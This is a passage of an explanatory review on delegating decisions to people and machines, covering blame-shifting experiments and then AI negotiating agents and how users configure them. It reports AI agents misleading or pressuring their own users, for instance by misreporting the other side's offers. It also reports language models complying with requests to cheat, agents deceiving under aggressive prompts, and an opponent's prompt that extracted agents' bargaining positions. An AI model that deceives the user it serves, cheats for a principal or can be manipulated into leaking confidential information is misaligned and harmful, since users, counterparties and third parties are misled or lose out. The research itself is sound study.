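A principal can also use a delegate to avoid punishment. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, groups of four students divided 20 points. Each group had a dictator, a delegate and two receivers. The points could be divided fairly, with 5 for each student, or unfairly, with 9 each for the dictator and the delegate and 1 each for the receivers. The dictator could choose the division or leave the choice to the delegate. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

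Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the unfair division. When a dictator delegated and the delegate chose the unfair division, receivers took 3.96 points from the delegate and 1.31 from the dictator. A dictator who chose the unfair division herself therefore kept 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points, slightly less than the 4.80 she could expect from being fair. Delegating earned her 5.93 on average, even though delegates chose the unfair division only 40% of the time.

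When receivers could punish, 56% of dictators delegated, compared with 17% when they couldn't. In another version, students played ten rounds with changing partners. The share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers continued to spare the dictators.

Blame-shifting resembles strategic delegation because it depends on how other people respond. But it doesn't require a delegate whose preferences differ from the dictator's, and in this experiment the two earned the same amount as each other under either division. The results also count somewhat against moral distance. When nobody could punish them, 66% of dictators chose the unfair division themselves, although they could have delegated the choice. When receivers could punish, the fair division resulted about as often with delegation (61%) as without it (63%).

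Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people blame each player according to how much his choice raised the chance of the unfair outcome. Given how the students behaved, that chance was about 39% before anyone had chosen. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the delegate's unfair choice raised it to 100%. By this measure, the dictator is responsible for about 2% of the increase and the delegate for 98%. Receivers punished the dictator more than this implies, since a quarter of the points they took from the two players came from him. But the measure predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal payoffs or unkind intentions.

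People can shift some of the blame for an unfair choice even to a die. Some dictators could let a computerised die decide, with a 40% chance of the unfair division. They lost 2.98 points when the die landed on the unfair division and 4.64 when they chose it themselves.

People may be punished less for acting through a go-between even when the go-between has no real choice. In Coffman (2011), *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, a player could divide $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to divide it to a third player. If she sold it for $10, the buyer had to keep the whole $10 to cover the price. The seller then had $10 and the poorer player nothing, the same as if she had kept the money herself. A fourth player, who could reduce her earnings, cut them by $4.30 on average after such a sale, compared with $5.22 when she kept the money directly.

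The reduction was small for less greedy choices. When the first player made $7, the punishment was about $2.03 with or without an intermediary. In a variant that involved taking money from someone, using an intermediary made no significant difference. So an intermediary doesn't always protect the person who uses one, and seems to help most when that person has made a very greedy choice. Coffman also found that people get less credit for giving to charity through an intermediary.

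There is less evidence on how people treat someone who hands a decision to a machine. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compared how participants behaved when another person had chosen to let a language model decide and when the model was randomly assigned to decide for that person. Participants were about equally considerate in both cases, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour. They don't seem to have resented the choice to delegate, but the result doesn't show whom they would have blamed for an unfair decision.

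### Fairness and cooperation through machines

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, ran a series of experiments that included the ultimatum game. People were fairer when they programmed a machine to represent them than when they acted for themselves, but they were less fair to someone represented by a machine than to someone they dealt with directly. The first result is evidence that moral distance doesn't always make people more selfish.

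De Melo and colleagues think this comes from having to decide in advance. Someone who writes a program has to say how it should respond to every possible offer, rather than react to one offer as they would in person. A social norm such as equal division is an easy way to make those responses consistent. In earlier experiments, people who had to state their choices for every case in advance tended to make more equal offers and reject more unfair ones, which supports this explanation. However, one study of the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game found no such difference.

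A responder who is fairer in this sense is also tougher. Suppose she would grudgingly accept $2 out of $10 in person but writes a program that rejects anything below $4. The program behaves like the delegate with a tough contract in the earlier ultimatum game. If the proposer knows the rule, the responder gets a better offer, even if she wrote the rule only because it seemed right.

The machine itself may have little effect on how selfishly people act. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, note that de Melo's participants were just as fair when they wrote down their choices for every case as when they programmed a machine. They also describe another experiment by de Melo and colleagues in which people cooperated more through programmable machines, apparently because programming made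 them think about the long-term consequences.

Their own experiment used a game much like Milinski and colleagues' climate game. Each of six players had 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round towards a group target of 120. As in the climate game, players faced a 90% risk of losing whatever they had left if the group fell short.

When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person chose one of five simple programs to play instead, 13 of 15 groups did, and when each person set up their own program, 7 of 8 did. The samples are small, and even if delegation made no difference, groups playing for themselves would do at least this much worse than the other two conditions combined about one time in six by chance.

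Some of the five programs gave the same amount in every round. One gave only when the others had given little, and another reciprocated, giving only when they had given enough. Participants picked the most generous program and the reciprocating one more often than a model based on how people had played in person predicted, and they picked the one that gave nothing less often. Only about 8% of those who set up their own program made it contribute nothing.

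Fernández Domingos and colleagues see delegation here as a commitment device. A player who means to give 2 every round may stop when she sees someone else giving nothing, but a program keeps to the plan. Unlike Schelling's kind of commitment, this protects the principal from her own anger or temptation, so it can work even if nobody else knows about it. It may also help explain why Milinski and colleagues' human representatives contributed less than people who played for themselves, while these programs did not. The human representatives could change their minds every round and had to think about re-election.

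Most participants said they would still rather play for themselves next time. When three people and three programs played together, only 11 of 16 groups succeeded, about the same share as with people alone. In the groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought people had contributed more than the programs, although the programs had contributed very slightly more.

### Cheating through machines

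*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people cheated more when they acted through machines, and that how much they cheated depended heavily on how they gave their instructions. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each one for a payment of 1 cent per spot. Reporting the true rolls earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

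In one study, 597 Americans had to use the method the researchers assigned them. In a second study, with 801 people, those assigned to a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves, and about half did. Results for those who used a machine were very similar in both studies. The table gives approximate figures.

| Method of reporting | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
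| In person | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls | 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from | 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Participants who cheated using rules had to write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6". Those using the dial could ask for more profit without telling the machine to misreport rolls. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong because people don't have to spell out what they want. But people were also less honest when they wrote rules than when they reported rolls themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Vagueness can't explain that difference, since a written rule is at least as explicit as a false report.

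The dial may make people look more dishonest than they are. It had seven settings, and only the one at the accurate end counted as honest. Someone who set it at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, close to the 15% observed. However, the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead, so this way of counting doesn't explain the whole pattern.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. They reported asking for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, roughly the same share as when people gave rules. They didn't request significantly more cheating from the machine than from the human.

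Machine agents followed instructions to cheat more often than human agents did. When asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Many human agents reported the rolls honestly instead, although refusing cost them money. In a similar experiment, participants reported their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while machines carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

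Machines can therefore increase cheating even if people ask for no more of it. A human agent's conscience limits how much cheating moral distance can produce, but these machines complied more often. If 20 out of 100 principals want an agent to cheat fully, these rates imply that human agents would do so for 5 to 8 of them and machines for 12 to 19.

Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the principal's instructions reduced cheating more than adding a general reminder about honesty and fairness. But all four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their exact compliance rates are a poor guide to current systems. The results on what people ask machines to do should stay relevant for longer, because they depend less on which machine people ask.

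People can also delegate by choosing an agent rather than instructing one. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, principals chose agents based on their past reports. The principals preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. As in the experiment by Hamman and colleagues, a principal could get a selfish result just by choosing an agent with a record of producing such results.

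### What people authorise after a hard negotiation

Deception in a negotiation works by influencing an opponent, whereas lying about a die roll helps a principal without changing what anyone else does. Mell, Lucas and Gratch, in *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), asked people which tactics they would let a software negotiator use for them. Participants rated 17 tactics, such as hiding their real limit, pretending to be angry or misrepresenting their goals, on a scale from "never" to "certainly". They did this before and after negotiating with a computer opponent over 20 items for up to ten minutes. The analysis covers 225 people.

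Some opponents made fair offers throughout, while others began by demanding almost everything and gradually gave way. Half of each kind were polite and half were rude. People earned 24.7 points on average against a tough opponent and 30.1 against a fair one. Those who had faced a tough opponent were afterwards more willing to authorise deception, although none of the opponents had lied or withheld information. Rudeness made no significant difference.

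This could be a strategic response, since people who had just lost points to a tough negotiator may have wanted one of their own. They may also have felt that tough bargaining by others made deception more acceptable. The experiment can't separate these reasons because it didn't compare the tactics people authorised for a machine with those they would use themselves. Its measure of deception is also broad, combining lying with withholding information and showing negative emotions. Many people would consider it quite acceptable to hide their limit.

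Still, it suggests that the fairness de Melo and colleagues observed may fade as people gain experience. A person who sets up a negotiator before she has ever negotiated may authorise only honest tactics, then change her mind after one bad deal.

### Why the machine experiments disagree

People became fairer in one of the machine experiments, more cooperative in another and less honest in a third. The experiments used different tasks, so the mixed results could have several explanations.

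Vague goals explain part of the difference. In the die task, far fewer people were honest when they set the machine's goal with a dial than when they wrote rules for it. De Melo's participants had to decide what their program would do in each case, so they couldn't leave the unfair part to the machine. But deciding in advance can't fully explain why they were fairer, because people who wrote rules in the die task were less honest than those who reported in person.

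Repetition explains little about whether delegation makes people more selfish. People were fairer when they programmed a machine to play the ultimatum game, which ends after one offer and one reply. In the study by Hamman and colleagues, principals made repeated decisions, and recipients still did worse when agents decided.

Seeing a victim doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from being selfish through an agent, either. The recipients in the dictator experiments were real people, and many got almost nothing from the agents. In the tax task the Red Cross lost money, and participants rated their support for it at 5.7 out of 7. Yet they told machines to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they told human agents to declare. Lying about a die takes only a few cents from a research budget, which is easy to excuse, so a better test would add a victim to the die task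 and leave everything else the same.

A more promising explanation is that selfishness costs the principal more in some tasks than in others. A low offer in the ultimatum game may be rejected. In the collective-risk game, suppose the other five players will contribute 100 units in total. If a player's program contributes 20, the group reaches the target and she keeps 20. If it contributes nothing, the group fails and she has only a 10% chance of keeping her 40 units, for an average of 4. In the die task, by contrast, lying could earn a participant another 25 cents and nobody could respond.

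Planning ahead may therefore help people see what benefits them, which is cooperating in some tasks and cheating in others. This would fit two other studies that de Melo and colleagues cite. In one, people were more demanding when they programmed a negotiator than when they negotiated in person. In the other, people's programs came closer to the recommended choices in game theory than people did when they played themselves.

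De Melo and colleagues also used the impunity game, which is like the ultimatum game except that the proposer keeps her share even if the responder rejects the offer. If people program more generous offers in that game too, they can't be doing it to avoid losing money.

In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still list as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. They suggest studying people and AI agents that interact repeatedly. The group includes Tom Lenaerts and Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the collective-risk and die experiments respectively.

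A simpler experiment could separate the effect of vague instructions from the effect of the cost of being selfish. Some proposers would tell a machine exactly what to offer, while others would set a dial between fairness and profit. Half of each group would face a responder who can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, and half would face one who has to accept. If vagueness is the main cause, proposers who use the dial should offer less to both kinds of responder. If the cost of selfishness matters more, offers should fall mainly when the responder can't refuse, with either kind of instruction.

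## What the human cases suggest about configuring AI negotiators

Someone who has an AI model negotiate for her is also choosing a delegate. She decides how it bargains through its configuration, meaning its settings and the written instructions (the prompt) she gives it. Firms already make this choice. Walmart, for example, uses AI agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026).

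The research on human delegates suggests an argument about what such users will do:

1. The way a user configures an agent changes how it bargains.
2. The other side concedes more to a tougher agent, so the user gets a better deal.
3. Users realise this and make their agents tougher than they would be in person.
4. When users on both sides do so, they lose deals or time, and both end up worse off.

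Good evidence shows that configuration changes how agents bargain, but evidence on whether tough agents get better results is mixed. Researchers have hardly tested which configurations users choose, or what happens when both sides choose tough agents.

### Patience written in a prompt

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 theory of bargaining by alternating offers, the more patient side gets more. A patience of 0.9 means that a profit in the next round is worth 90% of the same profit now. If the seller makes the first offer, has a patience of s and faces a buyer with a patience of b, her share of the surplus is

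(1 − b)/(1 − sb).

A seller facing a buyer with a patience of 0.9 gets 27% if her own patience is 0.7 and 53% if it is 0.9. If she sends an AI agent, she can write 0.9 in its prompt even if each round of delay reduces the deal's value to her by 30%. Liang and Xu call the number in the prompt "strategic patience" and the principal's real attitude to delay "economic patience".

The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller could make a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer could resell it for 60. The agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and got nothing if they failed. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, but in the main experiments each agent knew the other's patience number as well as its own.

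The patience values in the prompts affected how the agents split the surplus. When the buyer's patience was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, the buyer got 71% on average. With the values swapped, the buyer got 40%. The theory predicts about 91% and 13%, so the splits were much closer to equal than it predicts. Liang and Xu's main statistical breakdown explains only about 15% of the total variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounts for 90% of that explained part. The breakdown leaves out which company made the model.

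Liang and Xu tested whether a principal should misstate her patience. They set one agent's patience at 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, kept the other's at 0.9, and valued the profits using the principal's real patience. The table shows how many of the nine models earned the most, on average, with each setting.

| Real patience | Role | Matching it was best | Overstating it was best | Understating it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
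| 0.9 | Seller | 9 | not tested | 0 |
| 0.9 | Buyer | 4 | not tested | 5 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The highest patience setting was 0.9, so nobody with that level of patience could overstate it. Sellers did best with the most patient setting available in 16 of 18 cases. Buyers' results were much less regular.

Overstating patience can delay agreement, a drawback that Rubinstein's theory leaves out. In the theory the two sides agree at once, but these agents took three rounds on average. If each round of waiting reduces the value of a seller's profit by 30%, a setting that adds one round must raise her profit by at least 43% to be worth it. If the reduction is 10%, a rise of 11% is enough. For seven of the seller models, better terms outweighed any extra delay.

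Some buyers earned much more when their prompts understated their patience. With a real patience of 0.9, GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more and GPT-5-mini 234 more when their prompts gave it as 0.7. The two sides together could gain at most about 2,160 when demand was high and 960 when it was low. Buyers tended to do best with a stated patience of 0.7 when the seller made the first offer, perhaps because a very patient agent keeps haggling over an offer it should accept.

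Choosing the best setting raised the average result by between 18 and 75, depending on the role and the real patience, or at most about 5% of the average surplus. These figures overstate the gain because the best of the three settings was picked after seeing the results, so they partly reflect luck. Significance tests still show that the setting makes a difference.

The experiment's main limit is that the other agent's prompt presented the false patience as fact, so Liang and Xu did not test what happens when an agent has to guess its opponent's patience. They also held the other side's setting fixed, so they did not study what happens when both principals choose settings. Because both agents' prompts changed together, the results don't show whether a patient seller gained because she held out longer or because the buyer's agent expected her to.

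Real firms also configure agents differently from the experiment. According to Liang and Xu, commercial systems give agents permitted ranges and fallback rules but no number for patience. A permitted range is closer to the limit that Schelling's house buyer gave his agent, and the experiment didn't vary such limits.

### Asking an agent to be aggressive

Most people would probably just ask their agent to bargain hard. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) looked at such instructions in a market for real goods. In December 2025, the AI model Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then traded for them without further human input. In the version of the market whose deals were actually carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

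Aggressive instructions had no significant effect. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, which could easily be chance. These sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also told Claude to ask for about $26 more. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference was only about $1 and was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid slightly more than others, but this difference was not significant either.

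The choice of model made a clearer difference. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four versions, Opus got $2.68 more for an item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

This is weaker evidence against aggressive prompts than it seems. Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the instructions, which it classified by having Claude read the interviews. The estimates are also imprecise, and the one for buyers is compatible with aggressive instructions saving about $3 an item, more than the better model saved. An asking price is also part of an agent's mandate, so aggressive sellers may have earned more because they set higher asking prices, although they may also have had better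 things to sell.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations with each other over a lease, a job or the price of a chair. Another model scored each prompt for warmth (such as friendliness and empathy) and dominance (such as assertiveness and self-interest).

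Warm agents reached more deals but got less out of each one. Dominant agents got more out of each deal, but the two sides together gained less when they negotiated over several issues. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 80% of the time and gets 45 out of 100 per deal, which averages 36 per negotiation. A dominant agent that gets 55 per deal earns more on average only if it reaches a deal more than about 65% of the time. In the lease and job negotiations, warm agents earned more overall because more of their negotiations ended in a deal.

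The participants chose their own prompts, so those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones. MIT Sloan reports that the published version of the study covers more than 180,000 negotiations. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) also found that an agent's results depend heavily on who writes its instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the small effect of prompting in Anthropic's market.

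Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively can also make it less honest. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), agents in a game of conquest deceived others significantly more often when their prompts told them to negotiate aggressively. But the study's prompts also advised them to use deception when necessary, so the agents may have been following instructions.

### Toughness that the other side can't check

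In Liang and Xu's experiment, the other agent knew the patience setting, and the setting affected the split. In Anthropic's market, asking for aggression had no clear effect, and nobody told the other agents who had asked for it. This contrast fits the theory that a mandate works better when the other side knows about it, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this knowledge explains the different results.

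*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) gives some further support. It compared agents that had only a written description of their user's preferences with agents that could talk to the user. Other AI models played the users. A user could give guidance at the start, answer questions during the talks and approve or reject the final deal. The study covers 11,200 negotiations, with eight models and seven games.

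Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. They made more offers, and in most games they conceded less with each one. The gain disappeared when the user only sent passive replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when the user took part only in the opening conversation. So agents earned more because of what users told them, and having to get a user's approval didn't help by itself.

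Agents with a user present also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit more often, in 17.35% of negotiations compared with 2.92% without a user. In one case, the agent called a figure non-negotiable even though the user had described it as a target, not a minimum. Presenting preferences this way barely correlated with earnings (0.08). As with Schelling's house buyer, stating a limit wasn't enough to get a better deal.

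A user can therefore end up with a tougher delegate without choosing one. Agents in the study also misled their own users or pressured them without justification in 14.3% of negotiations, for example by misreporting what the other side had offered. The users in the study were simulated, and real users may react differently and might notice more of this behavior.

An opponent can sometimes work out an agent's character without seeing its prompt. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 backed down so consistently that its opponents came to expect it, which invited aggression. A seller who negotiates with an agent only once, over a used bicycle, has much less evidence of its character.

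### What users seem to want

None of these experiments shows that people configure agents to be tougher than themselves. Some of Anthropic's employees told Claude to make low offers and negotiate hard, but others wanted to seem nice because they were trading with colleagues. Anthropic did not compare these instructions with how the same people bargain in person. In the negotiation competition, prizes also depended on how satisfied the other side was, so the prompts don't show what people would write if they cared only about money. In the experiments on fairness and honesty, people who acted through machines sometimes behaved better and sometimes worse.

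Many people don't want to hand over control. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play trading games in groups of three. In one game an AI adviser suggested moves, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own plan, and in a third an AI delegate could act without the player's approval. All three used the same model. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser next time, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% no AI help.

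Groups did best when they had access to the delegate. Groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the possible gains from trade, and access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points. The gain was significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The adviser's suggestions were better on average than players' own ideas, but players often changed or ignored them. The delegate's trades also tended to help the other players, so toughness doesn't explain its advantage.

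Players couldn't configure the delegate, so the experiment doesn't show how tough they would have made it. But most of them preferred to keep the final say, and a delegate they can overrule can't commit them to a position.

Users may also struggle to learn which configuration works. In Anthropic's market, people rated the fairness of their deals almost identically whether they had the stronger model or the weaker one. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. If users don't notice that their agent bargains poorly, they are unlikely to notice that it is too gentle.

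### When both users can choose

A few theorists have studied the two-sided choice that Liang and Xu left out. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the design of AI agents as a game between the people the agents represent and show that its equilibria can be bad for everyone. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies users who give parameters to learning software that then plays a game repeatedly for them. It examines when the situation is manipulation-free, meaning that telling the software the truth is a Nash equilibrium. For the two competing firms described earlier, truth-telling would not be an equilibrium if each could see the other's setting.

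The negotiation competition comes closest to a practical test, since people wrote prompts for both sides. The agent with the best overall results reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates. In Liang and Xu's experiments, where every agent had similar neutral instructions, 98.9% of negotiations ended in a deal. The competition's weaker model probably doesn't explain its lower deal rate, since Liang and Xu's weakest group, which included the same model, reached a deal 96.8% of the time. But agents in the competition were also reminded that they could walk away, and the negotiations themselves were different. A later summary of *Advancing AI Negotiations* reports that long conversations, which were more common with dominant agents, often ended without a deal.

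If stubborn agents only take longer to agree, the loss may be small. A round of offers between AI agents takes seconds, so a deadlock that would hold up two trade delegations for a week might take the agents very little time to resolve. The loss would be larger if a manager had to approve every offer.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that groups can do well even if everyone bargains hard. In its trading game, purpose-built programs proposed very self-interested trades, which the other players often refused. Groups of these programs still achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gains. In the version with three kinds of chips, people achieved 59% and GPT-4o 62%. The programs were better at working out which trades to propose, and a refusal used up only one of nine turns. In Rasmusen's model, by contrast, being tougher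 can mean there is no deal at all.

### How AI agents differ from elected delegates

Human experience is a useful guide only if AI delegates resemble human ones in the ways that matter. The table lists seven differences between them and how each affects the case for making an agent tougher than its user.

| Difference | Effect on the case for toughness | What researchers have measured | What is extrapolation |
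|---|---|---|---|
| One user chooses, not an electorate | Stronger | Nothing directly | That users will think more strategically than voters |
| Any degree of toughness is available | Stronger, but mainly for small changes | The best patience setting varies by model and role | That users will find the best setting |
| Users can change the agent instantly and in private | Weaker | Effects of hidden mandates among people | That AI agents will treat hidden mandates similarly |
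| The agent has no career or money at stake | Unclear | How often agents accept deals they should refuse | Whether opponents will trust an agent's limits |
| Both sides may rely on the same vendor's defaults | Weaker if the defaults suit both sides | How models split the gains by default | How users will respond to the defaults |
| Opponents can probe the agent | Unclear | How much private information agents reveal | Whether users will hide their real limits from their own agents |
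| One user can run many deals at once | Stronger for large firms | Nothing directly | That firms will test settings and build reputations |

A user choosing an AI negotiator has more reason than a voter to work out which option would bargain best, because her choice always takes effect, while a single ballot almost never decides an election. She also has no primary voters or donors to contend with, and no shortage of moderates willing to serve, so if users still chose agents more hawkish or extreme than themselves, that would need another explanation. But she can't refuse a concession by saying that a sceptical parliament would reject it, though a user who works for a company could say the same of a finance department that has to approve the deal.

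Voters choose among only a few candidates, while a user can adjust her agent in small steps, such as raising its patience from 0.80 to 0.82. Such fine control is valuable because some distortion is almost always profitable if others can see it, as Heifetz and colleagues proved. But the theorem doesn't specify which direction a user should choose, and Liang and Xu's buyers needed different settings depending on the model.

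*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives an example of how exaggeration can backfire. An assistant writes a funny email if the user says she values humour above a certain level, and a professional one otherwise. A user just below that level can get the funny email by exaggerating. But if the assistant can also write an email that is both funny and professional, exaggerating may lead her to miss a version she would have liked better.

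The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that a user can easily change her agent. Voters can't quickly replace an elected hawk, but a buyer can show the seller a prompt with a $16,000 limit and change it a second later. Han and colleagues describe delegation to AI agents as a kind of commitment. It was one in Anthropic's market, where the rules kept people from intervening, but an ordinary user can usually interrupt her agent.

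An AI agent is harder to corrupt than a human one because it has no personal use for a seller's bribe. But it also has no bonus to lose or reputation of its own to protect, so its limit holds only if it reliably follows instructions. Liang and Xu told every agent to refuse deals that would lose money. In their main experiment, 19.2% of the weakest models' negotiations ended in such a deal, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable models. So current models can probably keep to a simple limit, at least when nobody is trying to trick them.

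Defaults complicate the comparison because many users will never change them. When two copies of the same model bargained in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer got 70% of the surplus on average with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. A seller using an Alibaba model may need to ask for toughness to get an agent as tough as she is, so a demanding prompt doesn't prove that a firm is delegating strategically. If both sides accept the same balanced default, they may avoid a clash, as people do when an equal split seems obvious. But Qian and colleagues found that the older models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro made generous offers, which a user with a tougher agent might exploit.

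An opponent can also question an AI agent in ways that would seem absurd with a human. The competition prompt that claimed the most value got other agents to reveal their bargaining positions. Part of it told them that their answer would stay hidden and that they should be as honest as possible, according to MIT Sloan. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much sensitive information an opponent could recover from a single reply, giving more weight to more damaging facts. The average was 11% for Claude Opus 4.8, 19% for GPT-5.5, and between 37% and 58% for three small open models. Special training reduced the average for one of the open models from 37% to about 6%.

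Leaks help a user if they reveal a tough mandate but hurt her if they reveal that she would pay more, so she has a reason to tell the agent only the limit she wants it to defend. Suppose she would pay up to $20,000 for a house but tells the agent that $16,000 is the most she can pay. The seller can't learn about the other $4,000 by questioning the agent, because the agent doesn't know about it. He may still suspect that users do this and hold out for more.

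A firm that conducts thousands of negotiations can also accept that some will fail. Suppose a gentle setting earns $100 a deal and fails 2% of the time, while a tougher one earns $115 and fails 10% of the time. The averages are $98 and $103.50, so the firm should choose the tougher setting. Someone selling her only car might prefer the gentle one. The firm can also try both settings on similar suppliers and see which earns more, whereas a voter never finds out what the losing candidate would have achieved. And if the firm's agents refuse bad terms year after year, suppliers may come to believe that they always will, even though the firm could change the prompt at any time.
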